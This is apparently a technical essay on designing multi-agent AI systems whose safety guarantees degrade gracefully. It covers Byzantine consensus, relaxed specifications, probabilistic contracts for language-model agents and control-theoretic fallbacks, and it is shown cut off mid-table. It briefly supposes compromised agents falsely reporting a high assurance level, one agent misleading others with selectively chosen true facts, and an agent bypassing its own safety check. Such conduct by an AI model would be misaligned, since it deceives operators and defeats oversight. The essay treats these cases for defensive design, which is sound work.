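# Designing multi-agent systems whose safety guarantees weaken gracefully under uncertainty

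## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to weaken gracefully?

Graceful degradation is the planned weakening of a system's function, or of the promises its designers make about it, in steps or gradually, in proportion to what has gone wrong. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, the engineering of systems that must keep working when some of their parts fail. It also applies to multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs, many now built on large language models, that share a task or vote on decisions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control and networked systems, lists multi-agent coordination as the most used pattern and the least analyzed, and reports that certificates of a whole group's stability are rare.

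Suppose seven AI agents vote on changes to a live payment system, such as a new fraud rule, a database migration, or a different source of exchange rates. A change goes live once five agents endorse it. This required number of endorsements is called the quorum. One person, the operator, supervises the group and can restrict, stop or overrule it. The designers promise that the voting works as long as at most two agents are faulty, whatever the faulty agents do.

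Then a third agent becomes faulty. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual guarantee as full correctness with up to f faulty machines, beyond which "the system provides no guarantees". Here f is two, so the third fault removes the whole guarantee. The payment system may still run correctly that afternoon, but the operator deciding whether to let the next change through has no guarantee to rely on.

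### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a promise that a property holds with a stated probability while stated assumptions hold. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, write it as a contract between an assumption A and a property Γ, in which Γ is true with probability at least p among the runs where A is true.

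Pr(Γ | A) ≥ p

The formula guarantees nothing when A is false. A lower bound that covers every case also requires an estimate of how likely A is, and the best available bound is then Pr(Γ) ≥ p × Pr(A). If p is 99.9% and the operator thinks there is a 95% chance that at most two agents are faulty, the bound drops to about 94.9%. The five-point drop comes from cases the guarantee doesn't cover, not all of which are failures. A dashboard that showed "99.9%" would state the contract's figure correctly but mislead readers about the safety of the system as a whole. The open problems that Bensalem and colleagues list for their approach include how such contracts can degrade gracefully when conditions drift after deployment, and how to extend them to several agents.

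For the seven voters, the property has two parts. Consensus safety means that no two correct agents commit to conflicting decisions, and liveness means that the group eventually reaches decisions. Gärtner (1999), in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, explains the pair with a road junction: two lights must never show green at once (safety), and a waiting car must eventually get a green light (liveness). A junction whose lights are all stuck on red satisfies safety but is useless because no car ever gets a green light.

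The assumptions mostly concern faults. An agent with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily, which includes lying and telling different agents different things. A limit on the number of faults is only one of the assumptions. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented PBFT, a protocol that made tolerating Byzantine faults practical on ordinary networks. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, that an attacker cannot break the cryptography and, for liveness alone, that message delays do not grow without limit. To make independent failures plausible under attack, they advise giving each machine its own implementation, root password and administrator. A system of seven copies of one language model with the same system prompt would not meet that advice.

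### Why two liars require seven agents

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the term "Byzantine" by describing generals who must agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. No method works for three generals if one may be a traitor. If a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat", the first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying because he receives the same messages in both cases. If some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating m of them, which would solve the impossible three-general problem. Coping with m traitors therefore requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

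Unforgeable signatures remove this limit in Lamport and colleagues' setting, where a general can tell that a message is missing. On a network like the internet, nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one, so the limit applies again even though Castro and Liskov's machines sign their messages. They reason that a group of n agents, of which f may be faulty, must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f, because the faulty ones may stay silent. But the silent agents may be honest and slow, in which case f of the agents that answered may be faulty. The n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must exceed 3f. The smallest such group has 3f + 1 agents, or seven when f = 2.

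The quorum of five also prevents two conflicting changes from both being approved, provided at most two of the seven agents lie. Any two sets of five agents share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest, and an honest agent does not endorse conflicting changes. With three liars, this protection fails. Two honest agents and the liars can approve one version of a change while the other two honest agents and the same liars approve another, giving each version five endorsements.

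Frank and colleagues derive exact conditions for PBFT. With seven agents and quorums of five, safety requires fewer than three Byzantine agents, and liveness requires at least five correct ones. These conditions give four situations for the payment group.

| State of the seven agents | Can correct agents commit to conflicting changes? | Can the group still decide? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Byzantine | No | Yes |
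| Three crashed | No | No |
| Two Byzantine, one crashed | No | Only if a liar cooperates |
| Three Byzantine | Yes | Only if a liar cooperates |

The usual promise, "correct with up to two faults", doesn't distinguish between the last three rows, even though in two of them the group can stall but cannot contradict itself. Course slides from the University of Washington state the protocol's aim more precisely, as safety under f faults of any kind or any number of crashes. So part of the sudden loss of safety comes only from how designers word the promise, and they could fix that part without changing the protocol. In the last row the loss is real, and it is hard to detect because three competent liars have no reason to look any different from three honest agents.

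### Function, guarantee and confidence

When a system gets into trouble, its performance, the guarantee its designers can make about it, and confidence that the guarantee holds can each decline without the others. People tend to confuse the three.

A system can be designed to lose function without weakening its safety guarantee. Gärtner's example is the ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was designed to keep working after a single component failed and to stop in a safe state after two successive failures. Stopping would prevent the launch, but the guarantee that the cargo and launch site are protected would still hold, and so would the reasons for believing it. Similarly, when three agents in the payment group crash, no changes go through, including conflicting ones. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*,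 call such a state a degraded mode when the system still offers part of its service, such as a slow, limited or emergency version.

The dangerous case is when a guarantee weakens while the system keeps working and its operators stay as confident as before. North American grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires that the grid can lose its single most important element at any moment without a cascade of failures. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed shortly after 14:14. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that nobody in the control room realised for over an hour that the computers were not working properly. A major line tripped at 15:05, and the investigators' simulations show that from then on one more failure could have pushed the grid past its limits. The grid had lost its N-1 protection,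 but customers still had electricity. The operators, unaware of the lost protection or the broken alarms, believed conditions were satisfactory and used outdated readings to discount telephone calls from neighbouring utilities that told them otherwise.

Confidence in a guarantee can fall while the guarantee still holds, as when someone discovers a flaw that has not yet caused a failure. Frank and colleagues mention two services, Azure Confidential Ledger and the key recovery service of the messaging app Signal, that rely on special processor hardware to resist tampering. When researchers find a flaw in that hardware, every machine of that type becomes more likely to be attacked at once. Attackers may not have touched any of the machines when the flaw is announced. In that case the service still runs, and the assumption about faults and the guarantee both still hold, but the reason to believe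 that they hold is gone.

Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction between methods of dealing with faults. Preventing and tolerating faults help provide a trustworthy service, while removing and forecasting faults give people grounds for confidence in it. A team can do one well and the other badly. In the payment group, seeing the agents vote normally is therefore evidence that the group is functioning, but very weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

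### Masking faults, degrading and halting

Strict fault tolerance hides faults. With one or two faulty agents, the payment group keeps both safety and liveness, and the operator need not notice anything. Gärtner calls this masking and describes it as the most desirable and most costly form of fault tolerance. Graceful degradation applies when masking is no longer possible. *Graceful degradation via versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) presents it as a complement to fault tolerance because systems in practice sometimes violate their failure assumptions, and a design that does not provide for that case risks becoming completely unavailable. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division, defining fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe as separate regimes.

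The other alternative is to halt. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see, and whose halting the others can detect. A whole group can follow the same policy and stop at the first doubt.

Halting is often the better choice, and designers of elaborate fallback schemes probably underrate it. It suits a system that is safe when stopped and whose errors do damage faster than anyone can diagnose them. A nuclear reactor shuts down for that reason, but an air traffic control centre cannot switch off with aircraft overhead. Halting is also easier to detect, since Gärtner observes that users readily notice a lack of progress and an operator then restarts the system, while a wrong result can go unnoticed. Every intermediate mode also adds behaviour to test and relies on detection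 and correction mechanisms that must survive the faults they handle.

For the payment group, the answer depends on what stops. Halting the votes does little harm on most days, since yesterday's configuration stays in place and customers can keep paying, whereas halting the payments does serious harm at any hour. But if the change awaiting a vote would fix a flaw that is being used to steal money, halting the votes prolongs the theft. A reduced mode in which the operator alone can approve a small class of emergency repairs would justify its added complexity in that case.

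### Agreement is not correctness

All of this concerns whether the agents agree, but the payment company wants to know whether the change is good, and consensus does not establish that. Lamport and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They said this is hard to formalize because it requires defining a bad plan, and they did not try. They relied on majority voting instead, arguing that a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad".

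The argument assumes that loyal generals have sound opinions. Suppose seven honest agents read a migration plan that treats Japanese yen as if the currency had cents, and all seven miss the mistake and vote for the plan. No agent is faulty in the protocol's sense, and safety and liveness both hold, but the system charges Japanese customers a hundred times too much.

In PBFT, Castro and Liskov require the machines to be deterministic and to start from the same state, so an endorsement certifies the content and order of a request but not whether the request is wise. They point out that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file, and all the correct machines will store it consistently. Their remedy is access control, which limits who may write. They also concede in their conclusion that the method cannot mask a software error present in every machine. Agents built on one model are likely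 to share errors of judgment in a similar way. A guarantee for the payment group therefore needs separate claims about agreement and about the quality of the change, each with its own evidence.

### What a good design has to deliver

Satellite navigation for aircraft is a working example of a guarantee that weakens gracefully. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) corrects GPS signals over North America and offers pilots different levels of service. The FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions* sets alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically for LPV, the more precise level. A less precise level, LNAV/VNAV, has its own limits. With each position, the system supplies a protection level, which is a bound on how far off that position could be. When this bound exceeds the alert limit, the aircraft can no longer use that level of service, even if the position is accurate.

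The payment group needs a few similar assurance levels, each with a name, a guarantee and a list of permitted actions. At the top level, the agents might approve any change. One level down, they might approve only changes that the operator can reverse, and below that, only emergency repairs that the operator signs. Each lower level must rest on assumptions that still hold when those of the level above fail. For example, a lower level that still assumes at most two faulty agents would give no protection if a third became faulty.

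The group must also report its current level truthfully. A National Academies account of the WAAS safety analysis defines "hazardously misleading information" as a true error larger than the guaranteed protection level. A 60-metre position error is therefore acceptable if the stated bound is 100 metres, but a 30-metre error is not if the bound is 20. The payment group would make the equivalent mistake if it displayed the top level while three agents were compromised. If the agents vote on which level to display, three compromised agents may be able to cause this. FirstEnergy's alarm system had a related weakness because it had no alarm for its own failure.

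Someone also needs time to act when a guarantee weakens. WAAS must warn a pilot close to the ground within six seconds. Grid rules in 2003 gave operators 30 minutes after a failure to make the grid ready for the next one. In the payment group, the time to act lasts from the drop in level until a bad change does irreversible harm. The designers can lengthen it by holding approved changes in a queue before they go live. How long to hold them depends on how quickly one operator, perhaps busy with something else, can notice the warning, understand it and intervene.

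## How can a guarantee be written so that a small breach of its assumptions costs little?

Engineers usually write a guarantee as an implication, in the form "if assumption A holds, then property G holds". In logic this means the same as "A is false or G is true", so any behaviour satisfies it once A fails. For the payment group, A might be "at most two agents are faulty" and G "no conflicting changes go live". When a third agent becomes faulty, the group satisfies this specification whether it stops and alerts the operator or approves every change it receives. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, call this clearly inadequate, because nobody fully knows a system's environment at design time and some assumptions will inevitably fail. A tool that generates a controller automatically from such a specification may produce either behaviour, since both satisfy it.

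Repairing the flaw requires defining a small breach. Computer scientists have measured the size of a breach by which constraints still hold, how much history is missing, how often a requirement fails, and by probability or distance.

### Dropping one constraint at a time

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) introduced the relaxation lattice, in which the designer lists the constraints a system should satisfy and provides a specification for each subset of them. The specification for the full set describes the preferred behaviour. If a fault makes one constraint impossible to satisfy, the specification for the remaining constraints applies, and it permits extra behaviour that Herlihy and Wing call "undesired but tolerated". They used the method for crashed sites and broken networks, programs that read a value too soon after another program wrote it, and security breaches.

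For example, suppose the queue where the payment group holds approved changes has two constraints: changes leave in the order they were approved, and each change leaves only once. The group approves changes A, B and C in that order.

| Constraints that still hold | Example of a permitted sequence | Changes the group may still release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order and once | A, B, C | Any |
| Once | B, A, C | Those that don't interact with another change in the queue |
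| Order | A, A, B, C | Those that do no harm when applied twice |
| Neither | B, A, B, C | Those that meet both conditions |

Even the bottom row rules out releasing a change D that the group never approved, so the lowest level still excludes something.

Neither of the two middle rows is stricter than the other. Releasing new software before the database migration it needs could stop payments, while applying a 2% fee increase twice would raise fees by 4.04%. The worse error depends on the changes in the queue that day. A lattice can leave such pairs unranked, because it requires only that any two levels have a nearest common level above them and a nearest one below.

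Researchers have designed queues of both kinds, though mostly for speed or simplicity. *Relaxation for Efficient Asynchronous Queues* (Baldwin, Hausman and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the order, so that a request for the oldest item may return, say, the third-oldest. *Relaxed Queues and Stacks from Read/Write Operations* (2020) instead allows several requests to remove the same item. Its specifications state exactly in which runs this may happen and require strict behaviour in the others, especially when requests arrive one at a time. *Between Linearizability and Quiescent Consistency* (2014) similarly permits more disorder as more processes use the data at once, and none when only one process does. It criticizes the alternative of a fixed limit on disorder, under which some disorder may appear even in sequential use.

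A relaxed specification needs to define when the relaxation applies as well as what it permits. A payment queue that may release the third-oldest change at any time has a weaker guarantee, not one that degrades gracefully. For graceful degradation, the designers must tie out-of-order release to a condition, such as a broken network link.

The obvious difficulty is the number of specifications. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) point out that the designer must specify a response for every point in the lattice, which grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Going from two constraints to ten raises the number of specifications from four to 1,024.

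### Answering from an incomplete history

Zhou and colleagues specify degraded behaviour in terms of a system's own past, which avoids having to list constraints. For example, so many servers in a storage system may fail that the latest version of a record is unavailable. A conventional system would then return an error, but theirs answers from an earlier state, provided that state is coherent.

Returning the newest surviving version of each record would not be good enough. Suppose one command moves €100 from account X to account Y, and then the servers holding X's new balance fail. The newest surviving versions would show the €100 in both accounts. Zhou and colleagues offer three specifications that exclude this kind of half-finished command:

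- Prefix linearizability allows only the state after the first k commands in their actual order, which is the system as it stood at some past moment.
- Prefix serializability allows the system to reorder the commands first, as long as every command would still have read the same values and produced the same response, and the final state would be unchanged.
- Subsequence linearizability allows the system to leave out commands as if someone had undone them, as long as the remaining commands find the same values as they originally did.

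Their example is a repository of source code. Programmers updated its Perl package in January and March, and its Python package in February and April. Then the March version of Perl becomes unavailable. Under the first specification, users get the whole repository as it stood in February, so they also lose the April version of Python. Under the second, they get January's Perl with April's Python, two versions that were never current at the same time. Now suppose someone also ran a command at the end of March to collect statistics on the whole repository. That command read March's Perl and February's Python, so the system can no longer reorder the updates to reach April's Python. The third specification lets the system undo the statistics command and return April's Python anyway, although the statistics may then make no sense.

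Zhou and colleagues measure the loss by the number of commands that the degraded state doesn't reflect, which they call the degradation degree. In an example with five commands and one lost version, the three specifications leave out four, three and two commands respectively. The weaker specifications preserve more work but risk breaking hidden dependencies, since April's Python may need a feature that only March's Perl has. Similarly, a payment company that lost its latest fee schedule could either roll everything back to Monday or combine Monday's fees with Thursday's exchange rates, at the risk that one had been set with the other in mind.

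These specifications cover only reading. If the loss is permanent, the system can adopt the recovered state and continue. If the missing version may come back, any update made in the meantime starts a second branch of history, which the application must later merge with the first. In a payment system, a customer might spend the same balance in both branches, so a sensible lower level would answer queries but hold back updates. The scheme also needs extra storage, and Zhou and colleagues had not measured how much.

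Their survey of related work includes BFT2F, a protocol by Li and Mazières that addresses the payment group's problem more directly. It uses 3f + 1 servers and keeps a weaker form of consistency when more than f, but no more than 2f, are Byzantine. With seven servers, this weaker guarantee holds when three or four are Byzantine, while PBFT's usual guarantee covers at most two.

A further requirement applies when a group of agents is part of a larger system. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* defines a construction as gracefully degrading if, once too many components fail, the whole fails only in the ways that its components can. A group of seven agents that can only crash should then at worst stall, so designers of the larger system can treat the group as one more part that may crash. The property does not help with Byzantine agents, because they can already fail in any way.

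### Five degrees of "always"

Linear temporal logic is a language for requirements about behaviour over time, such as "p is always true" or "p is eventually true". A requirement is ordinarily either true or false of an infinite run of the system, so "always p" is equally false whether p fails once or never holds. Tabuada and Neider keep the language but replace the two truth values with five.

| Value of "always p" | Behaviour of p during the run |
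| --- | --- |
| 1111 | True at every step |
| 0111 | False at only finitely many steps |
| 0011 | True infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | True at only finitely many steps |
| 0000 | False at every step |

The four digits record, in order, whether p is always true, always true from some point on, true infinitely often, and true at least once. Each condition implies the ones after it, so only these five combinations can occur.

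Under the rule for implication, "always p implies always q" has the value 1111 if the value of "always q" is at least as high as that of "always p". Otherwise it has the value of "always q". If a system scores 1111, its guarantee can therefore fall no further than its assumption has.

Let p be "at most two agents are faulty" and q be "no conflicting changes are live". In both of the following runs, a third agent is faulty during steps 4 to 6, until the operator replaces it, so "always p" has the value 0111.

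In one run, conflicting changes are live during steps 5 to 7. The operator removes them and they never return, so "always q" is also 0111 and the implication is 1111. In the other run, the conflict damages a shared record and persists from step 5 onwards. q is then true at only four steps, so "always q" and the implication are both 0001. In ordinary logic, the implication is true in both runs because "always p" is false in each.

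The five values also produce useful weaker forms of liveness. Suppose every submitted change must eventually get a decision. One level down, decisions must keep coming for as long as changes keep arriving, but the group may skip some changes. At the next level down, decisions must keep coming only if, from some point on, a change is submitted at every step. Tabuada and Neider note that computer scientists already knew these conditions as strong and weak fairness, and they take the match as a sign that the five values are natural.

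Unlike several earlier approaches, the method does not require the designer to supply costs or weights, but its values are coarse as a result. One bad step and a million bad steps both receive the value 0111. When a specification has several assumptions, their combined value is that of the worst one, so two broken assumptions count no more than one. The values also describe infinite runs, while logs are finite. Once p has been both true and false, all three middle values remain possible however long the operator watches. Robust temporal logic is therefore a tool for checking designs, and a live dashboard could not display its values.

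Checking takes more computation than in ordinary two-valued logic. A factor of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of subformulas, becomes 5ⁿ. With ten subformulas, that factor rises from 1,024 to about 9.8 million.

The logic doesn't express probability, but a probabilistic extension is easy to imagine because the values are ranked. A designer could require that at least 99% of runs score 1111 and at least 99.9% score 0111 or better. Someone would then have to estimate those percentages.

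### Combining the probabilities of several checks

Bensalem and colleagues work directly with probabilities. They divide the safety checks for a language-model agent into three layers, each with its own contract. The user layer checks a plan against the user's instructions and the applicable policies. The operational layer checks whether the agent has permission to act in the current state of the world. The functional layer enforces limits while the agent acts. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

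In the payment system, these layers might check that a change matches what the operator requested, that no outage or other migration is under way, and that error rates stay within limits during the rollout. Suppose the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.98 and p₃ = 0.97. The simplest lower bound on the probability that all three hold is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 = 0.94.

0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

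The three layers fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of runs. In the worst case these failures never coincide, so at least one layer fails in 6% of runs and all three work in the other 94%. This bound doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, but it is useless when the layers are weak. If each of the three layers works in only 60% of runs, the lower bound on the probability that all three work is −0.2.

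A designer who has measured the conditional success rates can use the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second's rate among runs where the first succeeded, and then by the third's rate among runs where both succeeded. If 0.98 and 0.97 are these conditional rates, the product is the exact probability that all three layers succeed.

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

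If they are overall rates instead, multiplying them is correct only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the true figure could be anywhere from 94%, if the failures never coincide, to 97%, if they always coincide.

The quality of the estimates matters far more here than the choice of formula. If the second layer's true conditional rate is 0.94, the product falls to about 0.903. Bensalem and colleagues explain that such errors are hard to avoid because a language model may produce different plans from the same instruction, and because each step depends on earlier ones, while standard statistical bounds assume independent observations. Each model update also requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues present their formulas as a target for certification and acknowledge that nobody can yet use them as certificates.

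Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework that V. P. Bhardwaj published in 2026, is one attempt to measure compliance in running agents. Bensalem and colleagues summarize its central notion, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, as a contract holding with probability at least p, at confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps. The window length is the first thing to check in such a figure, because the chance of a breach grows with the number of windows. If an agent keeps its contract in 95% of windows, and the windows are independent, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting through a hundred of them without a breach.

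Agents with these contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without them missed. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since an agent without a contract has no rule to check its behaviour against. Still, minor violations could be an early sign that an agent is drifting, and the framework treats them that way. Bensalem and colleagues say that no theorem yet links the size of such violations to how much the guarantee weakens.

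### A proportional loss needs a way to measure distance

Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts to fill this gap. An assumption may fail by up to a tolerance ε, and the guarantee then weakens by at most Lε, where L is a constant. The designer has to establish that this bound holds.

loss of guarantee ≤ L × size of the breach, for breaches up to ε

This works well for quantities such as time. Suppose the payment agents guarantee a decision within 10 seconds, assuming that messages arrive within 1 second. If L is 5 and messages take 1.2 seconds, the decision can be at most 1 second late. If ε is half a second, the contract covers message delays of up to 1.5 seconds.

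Language has no comparable measure of distance. "Block payments above €500" and "block payments below €500" differ by one word but have nearly opposite effects, while two instructions with no words in common can mean the same thing. Existing methods can certify that a model tolerates a certain amount of noise in its input text, but Bensalem and colleagues note that these methods do not capture whether two plans are equivalent, and that nobody has yet built a suitable distance measure for the meanings that language models handle. Without one, "a small breach" is undefined for much of what the agents do, so the inequality cannot be applied, however much data is available.

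A distance measure alone would not be enough either. Faulty agents are easy to count, but under PBFT with seven agents, going from two faulty agents to three removes the whole guarantee against conflicting changes. No finite penalty per additional faulty agent describes that accurately. A contract about the probability that a third agent becomes faulty can weaken smoothly as that probability rises. To reduce the harm once a third agent is faulty, the designers would have to change the protocol, because rewriting the specification changes only what they have promised.

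The proposal also covers only single agents. In a group, one agent can mislead others without sending any message that looks malicious. For example, it might send them true facts about a database migration, chosen so that they wrongly conclude the migration is reversible. The user layer would not catch this, because it checks whether a human authorized the plan, not what agents tell each other. Bensalem and colleagues rank the extension to several agents as the most important structural work once the single-agent problems are solved, and they suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. That layer would help with forged instructions, but it seems less suited to true but misleading facts, which are not instructions.

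### Ranked levels or a single score

A designer can report either a level in a lattice or a single number. Any two numbers can be ranked, but some pairs of levels cannot, because a lattice gives only a partial order.

The reason to use a number is mainly practical. Shelton and Koopman's *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* argues that specifying every failure mode in advance and designing a response to each is impractical for complex software, especially in systems with hundreds or thousands of components. It proposes a measure called utility, which combines how useful the working parts are. A system degrades gracefully if failures reduce its utility gradually. For example, an elevator normally skips floors where nobody is waiting. If the software that chooses the destination fails, the elevator stops at every floor, which is slower but still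 gets people to their floors.

Shelton and Koopman did not yet know how to calculate utility in full, so they began with a simpler score. It compares the number of combinations of working components that leave the elevator usable with the number of all possible combinations, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a brittle system to 1 for an ideal one. By their counting rules, an elevator serving five floors has 69 components and scores about 0.78, even though the failure of any one of twelve components disables it. The score also treats the slow elevator and the perfect one as equally good. They further assume that a failed component stops producing output, which leaves out plausible but wrong output, a major worry with language models.

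Probabilities can obscure just as much, because a single bound does not distinguish between kinds of failure. The payment system's bound would still be 0.94 if the first layer succeeded 94% of the time and the others never failed, but every failure would then involve a change that the operator had not asked for. The sum allows a stronger layer to compensate for a gap in another, although Bensalem and colleagues maintain that this cannot happen. The degradation degree of Zhou and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it counts a missing spelling correction as much as a missing million-euro transfer.

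A fixed score also has to rank states whose order depends on the circumstances. On an ordinary day, a stalled payment group is better than one that may apply changes twice, but the opposite may be true during a theft that an urgent repair would stop. A partial order leaves the two unranked, which is accurate but doesn't help the operator choose between them. It also doesn't show how far apart two levels are, so losing a trivial constraint and losing a vital one each look like a single step down.

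For the payment group, it is probably best to let the assurance levels determine permissions and to attach a probability to each level's guarantee. The designers should not average the probabilities across levels, because the average would not correspond to any actual guarantee.

This arrangement also eases exponential growth. Designers can write one list of forbidden actions for each constraint that might fail, and when several fail together, the group avoids every action on the relevant lists. Ten constraints then need ten lists instead of 1,024 responses. Bensalem and colleagues combine the limits from their three layers in this way, applying the tightest numerical limit and every prohibition.

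The shortcut can miss interactions between failures. Suppose the group releases a change on Monday that sets the daily transfer limit to €500, and on Tuesday approves another that sets it to €200. Applying either change twice is harmless, and the two are never in the queue together, so both lists permit them. If only the order constraint has failed, Monday's change cannot return once it has left the queue. If only the once constraint has failed, Monday's change can return, but not after Tuesday's. If both have failed, Monday's change can be released again on Wednesday and restore the €500 limit. Checking every pair of constraints would catch this case, and ten constraints have only 45 pairs. However, some problems may appear only when three or more constraints fail together.

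## How do control systems fall back in steps?

A specification can describe a lower level of service, but the system also needs a mechanism that moves it to that level in time. Control engineers, who design the software that runs vehicles, robots and power grids, have built such mechanisms and proved that some of them switch the system to a safer behaviour soon enough.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

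The Simplex architecture lets a system use an unverified controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts. An advanced controller performs well but may be unsafe. A baseline controller is verified to be safe but usually performs worse. A decision module, also verified, checks each action the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller if the action could soon lead to a safety violation.

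Suppose a car approaches a stationary truck at 20 m/s, and its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 40 metres to stop, so once it is 30 metres from the truck, the baseline controller can no longer prevent a crash. Engineers call a state recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from there on, and the switch to that controller must happen while the state is still recoverable.

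The decision module therefore needs a margin. If it runs every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car may travel 2.01 metres before the next check and then need 40.8 metres to stop. The module must brake whenever the distance is below about 42.8 metres. The margin depends on the car's maximum acceleration and the time between checks, so engineers can calculate it without knowing how the advanced controller works.

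### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

For more complicated systems, engineers often calculate the margin with a control barrier function, h. It assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In every state, the controller must have at least one available action that satisfies this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant, although the general definition allows other increasing functions of h. If h is the spare distance in metres and α is 0.1 per second, a car with 10 metres to spare may lose at most 1 metre of it per second. With 1 metre to spare it may lose at most 10 centimetres per second, and with none to spare it must not lose any. A system that starts inside the safe region and always obeys the condition never leaves it.

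*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) uses the condition as a filter. The filter passes the original controller's command unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. Choosing h is the difficult part. For a car, h has to include speed as well as distance to an obstacle, because a fast car one metre from a wall is still at a positive distance but cannot brake in time. In general, h has to match what the system can physically do.

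### Giving every agent its own fallback

Mehmood and colleagues extend Simplex to groups of agents with no central controller. Each agent has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module, and uses only its own state and its neighbours' states. The safety rules concern single agents or pairs of neighbours, such as a minimum distance between two robots.

A rule about a pair of robots limits their combined motion, but neither robot knows what the other is about to do. The architecture therefore gives each robot half of the limit. In simplified form, if the spare distance between them may shrink by 1 metre per second, each robot may reduce it by up to 0.5 metres per second. This forbids some safe combinations, such as one robot approaching at 0.8 while the other retreats at 0.3, but the robots don't have to negotiate.

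At every time step, an agent's decision module checks what could happen if the agent carried out its advanced controller's command while its neighbours did the worst they physically could. If any barrier function could become negative before the next step, the baseline controller takes over. The advanced controller regains control only after passing a stricter check, which covers several steps and the worst possible commands from both the agent and its neighbours. The stricter check prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

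The proof for the whole group works by induction. If every pair of neighbours is recoverable now, the local checks keep every pair recoverable at the next step, and at every step after that. The proof assumes that the group starts in a recoverable state, that all agents run the architecture and update at the same time, and that the baseline controller always has at least one permitted action.

In 100 simulations of a flock of 15 robots, a standard flocking rule let robots come closer than the minimum distance, sometimes as late as 42 seconds into the 50-second runs. With the architecture added, this never happened, and the robots spent only 3.44% of the time under baseline control. When the baseline controllers ran the whole time, the robots stayed safe but the flock broke apart. The architecture also kept eight rovers apart on routes where they would otherwise have collided, and kept the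 voltage of a simulated microgrid within limits that it exceeded without the architecture.

In simulated flocks of 30 robots, neighbours could leave a robot in a crowded position with no permitted action. This happened in only about one in 5,100 of the states under baseline control, but 27 of the 100 simulations had at least one collision. Mehmood and colleagues then made the robots switch to baseline control earlier, whenever the set of permitted actions became too small. A moderate threshold reduced the number of simulations with a collision to one in 100 and raised the time under baseline control from 4.79% to 6.80%. A higher threshold eliminated collisions in the 100 simulations and raised that time to 9.38%. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and although switching earlier makes the dangerous positions rarer, there is no proof that they cannot occur.

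The requirement that every agent run the architecture matters most for the payment group. The theorem covers robots whose advanced controllers make terrible plans, but not a robot that bypasses its own decision module, as a Byzantine agent would.

### How a bounded disturbance costs a bounded amount

A barrier function's guarantee assumes that the system does exactly what the controller commands. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) shows how badly a small error can damage that guarantee. In one example, a quantity x must not exceed 2. Without disturbances, a controller that does nothing keeps x within the limit. But if x starts at 2 and a constant disturbance of size 1 is added to the control input, x grows without bound.

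They add a correcting term to the controller and prove a new limit, where d is the size of the largest disturbance.

x ≤ 2 + d²/4

With no disturbance, the limit is still 2. A disturbance of 0.5 raises it to about 2.06, and a disturbance of 1 raises it to 2.25. This property is called input-to-state safety, which means that a bounded disturbance enlarges the region in which the system is guaranteed to stay by a bounded amount. It is a provable form of graceful degradation, and it has the same structure as the robust contracts that Bensalem and colleagues want for language-model agents. Kolathaya and Ames restrict it to fairly small disturbances because a large one would enlarge the region to include states deep in the unsafe zone.

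Alan and colleagues tested the idea on a full-size truck following a vehicle that brakes hard. For repeatability, they fed the truck a recording of the vehicle's motion. An ordinary barrier function kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed on the real truck, because the actual acceleration lagged behind the commanded one and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². They then designed for disturbances of up to 4.5 m/s² and tried nine settings, running each three times. Four of the settings show the trade-offs. Margins are measured from the required distance, so a negative margin means the truck is too close.

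| Setting | Guaranteed margin | Smallest margin observed | Extra following distance |
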